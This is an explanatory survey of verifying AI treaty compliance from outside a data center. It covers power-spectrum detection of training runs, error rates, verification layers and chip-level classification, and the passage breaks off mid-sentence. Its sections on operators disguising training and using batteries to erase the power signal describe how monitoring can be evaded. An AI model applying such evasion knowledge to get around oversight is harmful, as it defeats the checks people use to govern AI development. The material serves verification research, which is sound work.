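# Inferring the purpose of computation in a data center from outside measurements

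## What an outside observer wants to know, and what can be measured

An AI data center houses thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The operator, who runs the site and controls its software, knows what those chips are doing. Its tenants, the customers whose work runs on the operator's machines, know part of this. Everyone else sees a large building with a heavy power line and a lot of cooling equipment.

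Researchers have begun to study how much an outsider who does not trust the operator could learn about what a data center's machines do. They call this outsider the verifier. The operator usually provides an account of what the machines run, called the declared work, and the verifier looks for evidence that supports or contradicts it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early paper on the subject, assumes an opponent that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and most later work assumes something similar. Much of the research concerns workload classification, which means identifying the type of computation, such as training, inference or non-AI work, from measurements that do not show its content. Most of the experiments date from 2026 and used single chips or simulated facilities, so their error rates may not hold at a working site with tens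 of thousands of chips.

### Three questions

An outside observer may want to know what kind of computation a data center is running, how much, or for whom and for what purpose. The answers can easily vary independently, and evidence about one often doesn't help determine another.

The class of computation matters because several proposed agreements would forbid training but allow inference. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, while inference runs a finished model to produce outputs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models. They concede that the political will for it is missing. Under their draft, monitoring starts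 with telling whether chips are running old models or training new ones, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) relies on the same distinction. Scher and colleagues also ask states to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers, since a mixed site may be harder to check. As a precedent, they cite the START I arms treaty of 1991, which barred intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier.

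A ban on all training would catch students and hobbyists, so the treaty draft needs a quantity as well. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that make up the work. Training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal, runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be free. Further training of models that predate the treaty would have to stop at $10^{23}$. The total for a run is the number of chips, times the operations each one achieves per second, times the seconds it runs:

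$$C = n \cdot r \cdot t$$

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia accelerator, would take 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$, which implies about $10^{15}$ operations per second from each chip. At that pace, 10,000 of them would pass $10^{24}$ in about 28 hours. Whether this breaches the draft depends on the class of computation as well as the amount. The draft permits it every day if the chips are serving an existing model, but if they are training a new one, the operator is in breach on the second day.

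Measuring the amount of computation can also help rule out a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of bookkeeping in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier checks the entries. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. If so, nobody has to classify the computation done in those hours.

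The question of who a data center computes for is older than AI, but it became urgent in 2026. On March 1, drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack and justified it by saying the sites supported American military and intelligence networks (Abuwasel 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). Several banks and a ride-hailing service reported outages. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, also describes attacks in Russia and Ukraine. Under the law of war, civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only when it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage (Schmitt 2026, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*). To apply that test to a data center, a belligerent needs to know who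 its tenants are.

A government that wants to keep civilians away from fighting also needs to know what a data center is used for. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime choices about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in wartime. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends that institutions commit to separating civilian from military staff, models, infrastructure and funding. An outsider would have trouble checking such a commitment with instruments, because an army's supply office and a supermarket chain can rent identical chips to run the same model. Shavit observed that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

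### What the chips do during training and inference

Instruments have a better chance with class, because training and inference make the chips do different things in a different order. Training is a loop. In a large run many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, and one turn of the loop, called an iteration, goes like this:

1. In the forward pass, each group runs its own share of the training text through the model and compares the model's predictions with the real text. The size of the error is the loss.
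2. In the backward pass, each group works back through the model and computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient.
3. The groups then synchronize: they send each other their gradients and average them, so that every copy of the model receives the same correction.
4. In the optimizer update, each group shifts its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop begins again.

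With $K$ groups, gradients $g_1$ to $g_K$ and a small step size $\eta$, the simplest version of the last two steps is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic circuits busy, but during synchronization they are mostly idle, waiting for the network. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the result as power draw alternating between a high phase and a lower one. The cycle repeats once per training iteration, or about once a second in large runs. No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest one finishes, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

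Inference uses only the forward pass, without computing gradients or updating weights. When a request arrives, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once in a short, arithmetic-heavy stage called prefill. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. Each token takes another forward pass, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. A busy service handles many requests together and adds or drops some at every step, so the work per step keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model decode as noise spread over a band of frequencies, with no regular cycle.

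Grid planners and data center engineers also care about the difference between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, because of its large synchronous peaks, while inference left about 21%.

### How close the observer can get

What a verifier can learn depends heavily on how close the operator lets it get. Satellite images require no permission and can show that a large site exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and says detection may fail below that.

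The next step is a facility meter, which measures power on the supply of the whole site. A verifier could clamp one around an input cable. It would take perhaps ten readings a second and record the total power drawn through the cable, including by cooling and other tenants. A probe on a rack (a cabinet of servers) or on a single accelerator board gives a much cleaner signal. Board probes can take ten million readings a second, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of this kind from an Nvidia H200 to check declared work. Installing probes requires entry to the building and, for full coverage, a probe on every board.

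Chips also produce telemetry, which consists of readings about themselves such as power, temperature and memory use, typically taken once a second. These cost almost nothing to collect. Network taps are more intrusive because they copy data that passes between chips. Inspectors can visit the site, count the chips and install cameras. Access to the code is the most intrusive option, since it lets a verifier read the program and rerun parts of it. It would answer most questions about the class and amount of computation, but it would also expose the trade secrets that operators guard most closely.

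More access does not always mean better evidence. Telemetry requires more access than the facility meter and gives finer readings, but those readings come from the operator's own chips through the operator's own software. The verifier can own the facility meter, and so depend less on the operator for its readings.

Different levels of access can also complement each other. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a determined state's work from power use alone, but that it might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labeled examples from the same machines. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Most treaty designers seem to agree. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and four include monitoring devices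 outside the chips.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete plan for combining such evidence. This working paper was written largely at the research institute RAND and draws on 18 expert interviews. It covers computation that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and it sets out six approaches, or layers.

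| Layer | How it would work | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The accelerator keeps and signs records of its own work | The operator's chips and the firms that designed and made them |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | The operator's network hardware, and its keys if the traffic is encrypted |
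| Analog sensors | Separate devices measure power, heat or electromagnetic emissions, while trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | The sensors and their installation, but not the operator's hardware or staff |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | That someone on the operator's staff will speak |
| Interviews | The verifier questions employees | That staff cannot all lie convincingly |
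| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and computer intrusion | The agency, which other countries may find hard to check |

Each layer is supposed to be enough on its own for the verifier to confirm that the operator did the declared work as described, that this work obeys the rules, that known sites are not also doing undeclared work, and that no hidden sites exist. A cheater will target whichever of these four checks is weakest, so a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that its weakest check catches it. Several layers work better than one because they fail for different reasons. For example, a state that tampers with its chips needs engineers to do it, and those engineers could disclose the tampering.

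Researchers disagree about which methods require trusting the operator. Kimpson and colleagues hold that on-chip records, network taps and methods based on staff all require trust in hardware the operator controls or in the operator's people, and that analog sensors outside the chips do not. Baker and colleagues view network taps more favorably, treating them as separate devices that both sides could vet. Both descriptions seem accurate but incomplete. The tap itself may be trustworthy, but the most thorough version requires redesigning the hardware next to the chip, and a tap on encrypted traffic is useless without the key. Unlike the other methods, intelligence work may succeed without any cooperation from the operator.

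Only the three layers that depend on people are ready to use. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technical parts have yet to be built or tested under attack. They are also unenthusiastic about workload classification, which they list among 15 supplementary methods. Their analog-sensor layer would compare detailed measurements with a specific declaration. Sorting work into training or inference is far coarser, and they judge it too coarse to complete any of the four parts of the job. It also cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, though it may be enough to verify a rule that bans all training at a given site.

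### How much an alarm is worth

Any such test can miss real cases and flag innocent ones. Its detection rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Kimpson and colleagues report a detection rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, using five-minute power traces from a simulated data center whose operator does not try to hide what it is running.

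It is tempting to read those figures as saying that a flagged site is almost certainly guilty. Whether it is depends on how common cheating is, which no instrument measures. Assume, purely for illustration, that 1 site in 100 is training when it has declared inference, and that a verifier tests 10,000 sites once each. A hundred of them are cheating, and the test flags 96. The other 9,900 are honest, and the test flags 99 of those. The verifier now has 195 flagged sites, of which 96 are guilty, or about 49%. In general, with detection rate $d$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $p$ of sites cheating,

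$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.96 \times 0.01}{0.96 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.49$$

If 1 site in 10 cheats, the share of flagged sites that are cheating rises to 91%. If 1 in 1,000 does, it drops to 9%. Under the original assumption, a clean result is much more informative than a flag, because only 4 of the 9,805 sites that pass are cheating.

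Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real violations only from 49% to 50%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 91%. When violations are rare, a designer should therefore care more about the false-alarm rate than about the last few points of detection.

A verifier who raised an alarm at every flagged five-minute window would accuse an honest site about three times a day, because each day has 288 windows. Repeated flags can also strengthen the evidence against a site. If two flags on the same site were independent, the second would raise the probability of guilt from 49% to about 99%. But flags often won't be independent. Kimpson and colleagues found that non-training jobs with a training-like cycle also trip their detector, and an honest site with such a job will trip it repeatedly.

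For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the machines, and partial penalties. An alarm that is right about half the time justifies the first two or three of these responses but is a poor basis for a penalty.

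## Detecting training from a facility's power supply

A facility meter records only a site's total power draw, so a training run can show up only if its chips' fluctuations line up in time. Suppose the power draw of each of $N$ chips swings by an amount $a$. The total swings by $Na$ if the chips rise and fall together, but typically by only about $\sqrt{N}\,a$ if they fluctuate independently, because most of the fluctuations cancel. The site's draw also grows with $N$, so as chips are added, a synchronized swing stays the same fraction of the total, while the fraction from independent fluctuations shrinks. With 10,000 chips that each vary by 30%, the total varies by 30% if they are synchronized and by about 0.3% if they are not.

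Chips in a large training run work almost in sync, because in each iteration they all wait for the slowest one. Inference servers fluctuate mostly independently, because requests arrive when users send them and one server's bursts of prompt processing aren't tied to another's. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes the variability of inference as random and that of training as a result of scheduling. The difference is easiest to see in a spectrum, a plot of how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. Inference spreads its variation over many frequencies, while training concentrates it in a narrow peak, called a line, at the iteration cadence, the rate at which training repeats its cycle of computing and synchronizing.

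That rate is about once a second, or 1 hertz (Hz), but it varies. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of production jobs on Nvidia's DGX-H100 systems in which the swings repeated anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Estimates of the size of the swing also differ. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate, while Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume a drop of about 30%. Either drop would be easy to see at a large site, where *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the swings at up to hundreds of megawatts.

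### Measured power profiles

In *POLCA*, a 2023 study of power use in cloud clusters, Patel and colleagues found that a training cluster's draw changed by up to 37.5% of the capacity set aside for it within two seconds, while an inference cluster's changed by up to 9%. At a 50-megawatt site, those changes would be about 19 and 4.5 megawatts. Individual inference servers had sharp spikes because processing a prompt often pushed a chip above its rated power. But the spikes on different servers did not coincide, so the cluster's total draw stayed fairly steady from second to second.

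The level of the power draw is much less informative than how it changes over time. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports power readings taken once a minute from a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Training a model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to answer questions about images drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts, and a stress test that only multiplied matrices on the GPUs drew 7.97. Two runs that trained the same image classifier drew 4.68 kilowatts with 512 pictures per step and 6.26 with 4,096. Someone who knew only the level could not have told the language model from the stress test, and might have taken the two classifier runs for different kinds of work. Readings taken once a minute also cannot show a one-second cycle.

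*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from servers with four H100s each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. The researchers read the chips' own power counters ten times a second while fine-tuning (training further) a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers. After about three minutes of loading, the power began to fluctuate rapidly, in a pattern consistent with alternating phases of computation and communication. The standard deviation of the total draw grew in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers' fluctuations had been independent, it would have grown with the square root of that number. The result is modest support for the idea that servers' power swings add up in full during a training run, because the test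 stopped at 16 servers and the standard deviation covers the whole session, including loading and pauses for evaluation.

Those pauses can produce larger swings than the iterations do. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, the draw moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts as the model generated test images. This happened one to five times per run, far too rarely to show up as a one-second rhythm. To measure inference, they ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one server, whose processors have a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts. The server drew about 2.8 kilowatts at a steady 25 requests per second, with sudden drops.

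They then used these measurements to simulate two whole sites, minute by minute over a year. One site ran training and fine-tuning jobs and the other served models to users. The ratio of peak to average power, a common measure of variability, was almost the same at both sites: 2.06 for training and 2.04 for inference at 40% average utilization, and 1.24 and 1.21 at 80%. Power use at both sites also varied with the time of day. Job submissions at the training site picked up after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m., while requests at the inference site climbed after 9 a.m. and fell off after 10 p.m. However, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* compares a single training run that lasts for months, viewed hour by hour, to a large and fairly constant industrial load, while inference rises and falls with the day and the week. A flat load could therefore hint at one very large run, but the simulated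 inference site's load was also flatter at higher utilization.

### Following a line that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues built their detector to look for the fast cycle. They had no recordings from real facilities, so they generated power traces with a model that Ko and Zhu had developed to study grid oscillations. Each simulated run gets a cadence $f_0$ between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and its iteration number $i$ lasts

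$$T_i = \frac{1}{f_0\,g_i\,(1+\xi_i)}$$

seconds. Here $\xi_i$ is a random timing error of about 10%, drawn afresh for every iteration. Power stays near its peak for 55 to 80% of the iteration and then drops by roughly 30% while the chips synchronize.

Kimpson and colleagues added the factor $g_i$ to make the cadence drift, as it does in practice. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and temperature changes shift its speed by another 1 or 2% over a day. In the model, a deviation persists for about 50 iterations before the cadence returns toward $f_0$.

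The simulated site gives 90% of its AI power to one large training run. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the remaining 5%. In the version without the large run, inference uses that 90% and the small jobs stay. The detector must therefore detect a large run against a background that already includes small ones. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own, which combines a constant load, random variation spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and brief pulses for incoming prompts. They deliberately made it noisy by simulating one big serving system instead of many independent ones whose fluctuations would partly cancel.

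The detector works through a five-minute trace in four steps:

1. It cuts the trace into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz apart, so the range it searches, from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, contains 23 frequency bins. The result is a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency was at each moment.
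2. It compares each cell with the median of its own frame. If $S_{kj}$ is the power of the variation in bin $k$ of frame $j$, and $\tilde S_j$ is the frame's median, the contrast is $L_{kj} = \ln(S_{kj}/\tilde S_j)$. A contrast of 0 is typical, and a contrast of 3 means about 20 times the median. A change in the site's overall load raises the whole frame and leaves the contrast alone.
3. It looks for the best path through the grid, choosing one bin $k_j$ per frame. The path earns the contrast of every cell it visits and pays one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames.
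4. It declares training if the score of the best path, averaged over the 36 frames, exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, the score is

$$V = \frac{1}{36}\,\max_{k_0,\dots,k_{35}}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{35} L_{k_j j} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{35}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right]$$

A training line that drifts slowly keeps a high score, because the path can follow it with only a small penalty. Random variation may produce strong cells in every frame, but their positions jump from one frame to the next, so the penalties for a path through them would cancel the gain in contrast.

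There are $23^{36}$ possible paths, or about $10^{49}$. The detector avoids trying them all by using the Viterbi algorithm, which engineers had already used to follow drifting tones in sonar recordings and in searches for gravitational waves. For each bin $k$ in frame $j$, the algorithm keeps only the score $B_j(k)$ of the best path that ends there:

$$B_j(k) = L_{kj} + \max_{k'}\left[B_{j-1}(k') - |k-k'|\right]$$

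The best path to any cell is the best path to some cell in the previous frame plus one more step, so the search can keep only the best path to each cell without missing the best overall path. The search takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons per trace.

Every trace has a best path, even one without training, so training is detected only if the path's score $V$ exceeds a threshold. There is no formula for the distribution of $V$ at a site without training, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated traces from such sites and set the threshold at about 0.91, which 1% of those traces would exceed. An inference trace they show as an example scored 0.73.

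When the operator did not try to hide the run, the tracker detected every training trace if the cadence drifted by no more than 0.4 Hz. It detected 99% at a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, all at a 1% false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues compared the tracker with a near-ideal test that uses the average spectra of both kinds of site, which a real verifier would not have. That test detected every trace, so the tracker's detection rate was at most four percentage points lower.

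Two simpler tests, which look for a line at one fixed frequency, performed poorly when the cadence drifted. The better one searches for the tallest peak in the spectrum. It detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz, and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz. Its detection rate fell because it builds the spectrum from segments of about 51 seconds, and a drifting line spreads across many frequencies in that time. The other, a standard statistical test for pure tones, never detected more than 3% of runs, because it needs a perfectly regular cycle and even the ordinary 10% timing errors spread the line too widely.

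The 1% false-alarm rate in these comparisons is a rough estimate, because each comparison uses only 200 traces without a violation. The threshold flags two of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. When violations are rare, the share of flagged sites that are in violation depends heavily on where the true rate falls in that range.

### What the meter has to record

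A real meter averages the power over a short window before it reports a value, and averaging weakens a fast cycle. For a cycle of frequency $f$ and a window of length $\tau$ centered on time $t$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_{t-\tau/2}^{t+\tau/2}\cos(2\pi f s)\,ds \;=\; \frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\,\cos(2\pi f t)$$

The meter still records a cycle of the same frequency, but its amplitude is multiplied by $|\sin(\pi f\tau)/(\pi f\tau)|$. If the window holds a whole number of cycles, the highs and lows cancel exactly. For long windows, the factor is at most $1/(\pi f\tau)$. The table applies the formula to three cadences.

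| Averaging window | Swing left at 0.5 Hz | Swing left at 0.9 Hz | Swing left at 1.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | over 99% | 99% | 96% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 second | 64% | 11% | 21% |
| 1 minute | under 1.1% | under 0.6% | under 0.4% |
| 15 minutes | under 0.08% | under 0.04% | under 0.03% |

The tracker's results follow the same pattern. It still detected 94% of runs with a half-second window, but only 32% with a one-second window. Those 32% were probably runs whose cadence was far from 1 Hz.

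The meter must also report often enough. Readings taken $f_s$ times a second can represent frequencies up to $f_s/2$, and anything faster reappears at a false, lower frequency. At one reading a second, a 0.9 Hz cycle looks like a 0.1 Hz cycle, which is outside the tracker's search range, and detection fell to 33%. Two readings a second were enough. Cadences between 1 and 1.5 Hz are still too fast for that rate, but the tracker finds them because they reappear inside its search range (1.3 Hz shows up as 0.7 Hz). Many instruments filter out frequencies they cannot represent properly. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the top of the search range. At minimum, then, the meter must report twice a second and average over no more than half a second.

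The filter may be worth the extra speed, because power equipment also oscillates. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes an oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that the American utility Dominion observed for about two hours in an area full of data centers. A facility owner confirmed that backup power units had caused it. An unfiltered meter taking two readings a second would show that oscillation at 0.7 to 0.8 Hz, in the middle of the training range. Averaging over half a second would still leave it at about 4% of its original size.

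The signal also has to get from the chips to the meter. Power supplies hold their input current steady for a moment, so according to Cheerla a facility cannot change its draw in much less than 50 milliseconds. That hides the fastest changes, but a one-second cycle is slow enough to reach the meter. A site's wiring could also happen to suppress a narrow band of frequencies. In the simulation, suppression that removed half the signal had almost no effect on detection, but suppression that removed 90% or more near the middle of the training range cut the detection rate to between 45 and 63%.

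Ordinary billing meters are far too slow. Many record energy use in 15-minute intervals, which preserve little of the cycle (see the last row of the table). Grid operators also have phasor measurement units, which report 30 or 60 times a second. Cheerla notes that even these are too slow for some grid problems, but their reporting rate is many times the tracker's minimum. In some places the utility may therefore already have the recordings a verifier would need.

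In about a year of phasor data from the grid, Dominion found a cycle of about 0.40 Hz. Cheerla reports that it first looked like a stability problem but turned out to be data center load switching between high and low power. The cycle is within the tracker's search range, though below the cadences that Kimpson and colleagues gave their large runs. The finding supports their assumption that a workload's rhythm can still be detected by a meter outside the facility, but it doesn't test their error rates, which would require knowing what the machines were running.

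Some production runs would fall below the tracker's search range, which starts at 0.3 Hz. A run that repeats every ten seconds, for example, has a cadence of 0.1 Hz. A slower meter would be enough for such a run, since even a one-second average keeps 98% of the swing. But a 16-second frame holds fewer than two of its cycles, so a verifier would have to use longer frames and get fewer of them from each trace.

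### Runs that the operator tries to hide

An operator who knows about the meter can alter a training run to disguise it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. The tracker detected training in at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. The fixed-frequency tests did much worse, and missed 88% of windows under one disguise that didn't slow training. The tracker missed 73% of windows under the strongest disguise.

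A training run lasts for days or months, though, so the verifier gets many chances. To combine them, Kimpson and colleagues gave each window a value $p$, which is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated innocent windows that scored at least as high. They converted this into a measure of evidence,

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and multiplied the values of $e$ from successive windows. For an innocent site, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the average of $e$ equal to 1:

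$$\int_0^1 \frac{dp}{2\sqrt{p}} = 1$$

The product therefore has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier keeps watching. A window with $p = 0.01$ multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row would raise the alarm, and an unremarkable window with $p = 1$ halves it.

The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites. Among runs with the strongest disguise, it flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence was not growing on average, so the test would probably never have flagged them. A different disguise hid 55% of windows, but the test still flagged every run that used it within six hours.

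Accumulating evidence this way makes an alarm far more reliable than a single five-minute flag. If 1 site in 100 is cheating with the strongest disguise, a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% mean that about 90% of flagged sites are cheating. With a single window, the figure was about 49% of flagged sites, even without any disguise. But the guarantee assumes that windows from an innocent site are independent. At a real site, the same unusual job might run for weeks and raise every window's score.

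Disguising training also requires more computation. Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on a single A100, an older Nvidia accelerator. With the strongest disguise, training took 93% more computation to reach the same loss. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the extra computation to 81%, while the disguise that failed within six hours added 267%. On a fixed number of chips, a 93% increase turns a three-month run into one of nearly six months. That might be prohibitive for an operator short of chips, but a government with chips to spare might accept it. Nobody has measured the extra computation for a large model, and disguises that the study did not try may need less.

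### False alarms from repetitive work

The tracker detects a repeating schedule, which work other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads: an ordinary program loop with a similar cycle, an oscillating power controller, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, a job that computes gradients but never updates the weights, and a job that runs a full training step and discards the result. They scored these loads with three decision rules that used more features of the trace than the tracker does. Every rule labeled all five as training in at least 97% of traces.

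Commercial inference can be repetitive too. Some services run prompt processing on a separate pool of servers, and some companies run large batches of documents through a model overnight. Both workloads repeat the same steps in sync. Kimpson and colleagues say these workloads may produce a training-like cycle, but they did not test either one. At sites that do this kind of work, the false-alarm rate could be far higher than 1%.

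A chip's power management can also make its power draw oscillate, at between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz in an A100 with a varying load. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers of separate chips aren't synchronized. Still, Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle falls in the same range, so frequency alone is weak evidence of where a cycle comes from. Gravitational-wave researchers keep a catalog of the frequencies their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could keep such a catalog for each site, but would need access to the site's hardware to compile it.

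If the rules permit training up to a certain size, a line in the power spectrum shows that a synchronized job is running but not whether it exceeds the limit. Determining that would require at least a measurement of total energy, which has its own weaknesses.

### Evidence from simulated sites

Every facility trace in the study came from the model, so the detection rates depend on the model's accuracy. Ko and Zhu took the figures for the training half from published measurements and reports of grid oscillations near 1 Hz, and data center engineers thought the resulting profiles looked broadly right. Ko and Zhu could not check the profiles more closely because operators keep facility measurements private. The inference half follows how serving software is known to schedule requests, but Kimpson and colleagues have not compared it with any measured trace. The lack of comparison matters more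 for false alarms than for detection, because the threshold depends entirely on the traces of innocent sites.

Measurements on one chip can't fill the gap. A single A100 doesn't have to synchronize with other chips, so its power draw of about 370 watts varies by only a few watts over each training iteration. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter but did not yet have the equipment. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes real traces of training facilities that show the expected low-frequency cycle. According to the same paper, power draw can also fluctuate 5 to 30 times a second within the high-power phase of training. A minimum-specification meter would miss these faster fluctuations. To test a detector, researchers would also need traces from sites known to be running only inference.

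The lack of measurements is a wider problem in power engineering. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centers behave as electrical loads, mainly during grid disturbances. He found no model of a specific facility that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance other than those used to build it.

A verifier would set the threshold separately for each site, using power traces recorded while the site was known not to be training. Someone would have to confirm that it wasn't, because if the operator trained during the calibration period, later training would look normal. Inspectors on site might be able to confirm this, but meter readings alone would not be enough.

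### Batteries between the chips and the meter

Grid operators want to get rid of the swing that the tracker looks for. When demand changes faster than power stations can respond, frequency and voltage leave their safe ranges, which can damage generators. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes an official of Texas's grid reliability body who compared AI data centers to steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps". The American utility Southern Company now limits how much a large customer's power may oscillate. According to Cheerla, the limit is 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, a range that includes every cadence the tracker can find. A 100-megawatt training run whose draw fell by 30% in each cycle would have to reduce its swings from 30 megawatts to 10.

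One way to comply is to install batteries. *EasyRider* describes a power supply for server racks in which filters remove the fastest changes and batteries absorb the slower ones, so that the draw from the grid changes only gradually. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough storage could erase the signal at the facility meter. This would not slow training, but the operator would have to pay for equipment that can handle the full swing, for batteries that wear out faster, and for some lost energy. Since grid rules may require this equipment anyway, a verifier couldn't treat its presence as a sign of bad faith.

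Partial smoothing may leave a detectable signal. Southern Company's limit would still allow a swing of several megawatts, and the tracker only needs the line to stand out from other variation at similar frequencies. No one has tested how much operators can smooth a real site's power draw before the line disappears.

If the batteries flatten the load, the verifier can put a meter between them and the chips, where the cycle is still intact. It could also meter the batteries themselves, since they have to charge and discharge in time with the training run to cancel its swings. Either approach is fairly easy if one large battery serves the whole building or a row of racks. *EasyRider* puts the batteries inside the racks, and with a design like that the verifier would need a meter in every rack it wanted to check. Power metering would then largely lose its main advantage, which is that a verifier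 can clamp one instrument around an input cable and stay out of the operator's hardware.

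## Classifying the work of a single chip

Readings from a single machine or chip preserve details that cancel out at a facility meter, but the verifier needs readings from every chip it wants to check.

Researchers don't know in advance what training looks like in such readings, so they use software that learns from examples. They run jobs of a known class, record the readings, and reduce each recording to a list of numbers called features, such as the average power or the strength of a repeating cycle. The software, called a classifier, then learns which combinations of features go with which class. It is fairly easy to get high accuracy on jobs that resemble the examples, but a verifier also needs accuracy on unfamiliar programs and machines, and against operators who want to mislead it.

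### Scientific computers and cloud bills

Supercomputing centers had an early use for identifying programs, because their users sometimes run unauthorized ones. In 2014, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation machine. Copos and Peisert (*Catch Me If You Can*, 2020) tried to identify programs with one power sensor on a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The sensor recorded 120 readings a second while the rack ran standard test programs that imitate scientific calculations.

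The results varied widely by program. The classifier identified three demanding programs without error. It also found every run of a sorting program, but it gave the same label to so many recordings of other programs that only 17% of those labels were right. It recognized 3% of the recordings of another program and mistook the rest for other programs. With recordings of ten other programs mixed in, it still identified one of the demanding programs about 93% of the time.

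In 2021, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, adapted the method to an IBM server in Potsdam, to help scheduling software decide where to run each job. They report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a label's uses that are correct) with the detection rate $R$:

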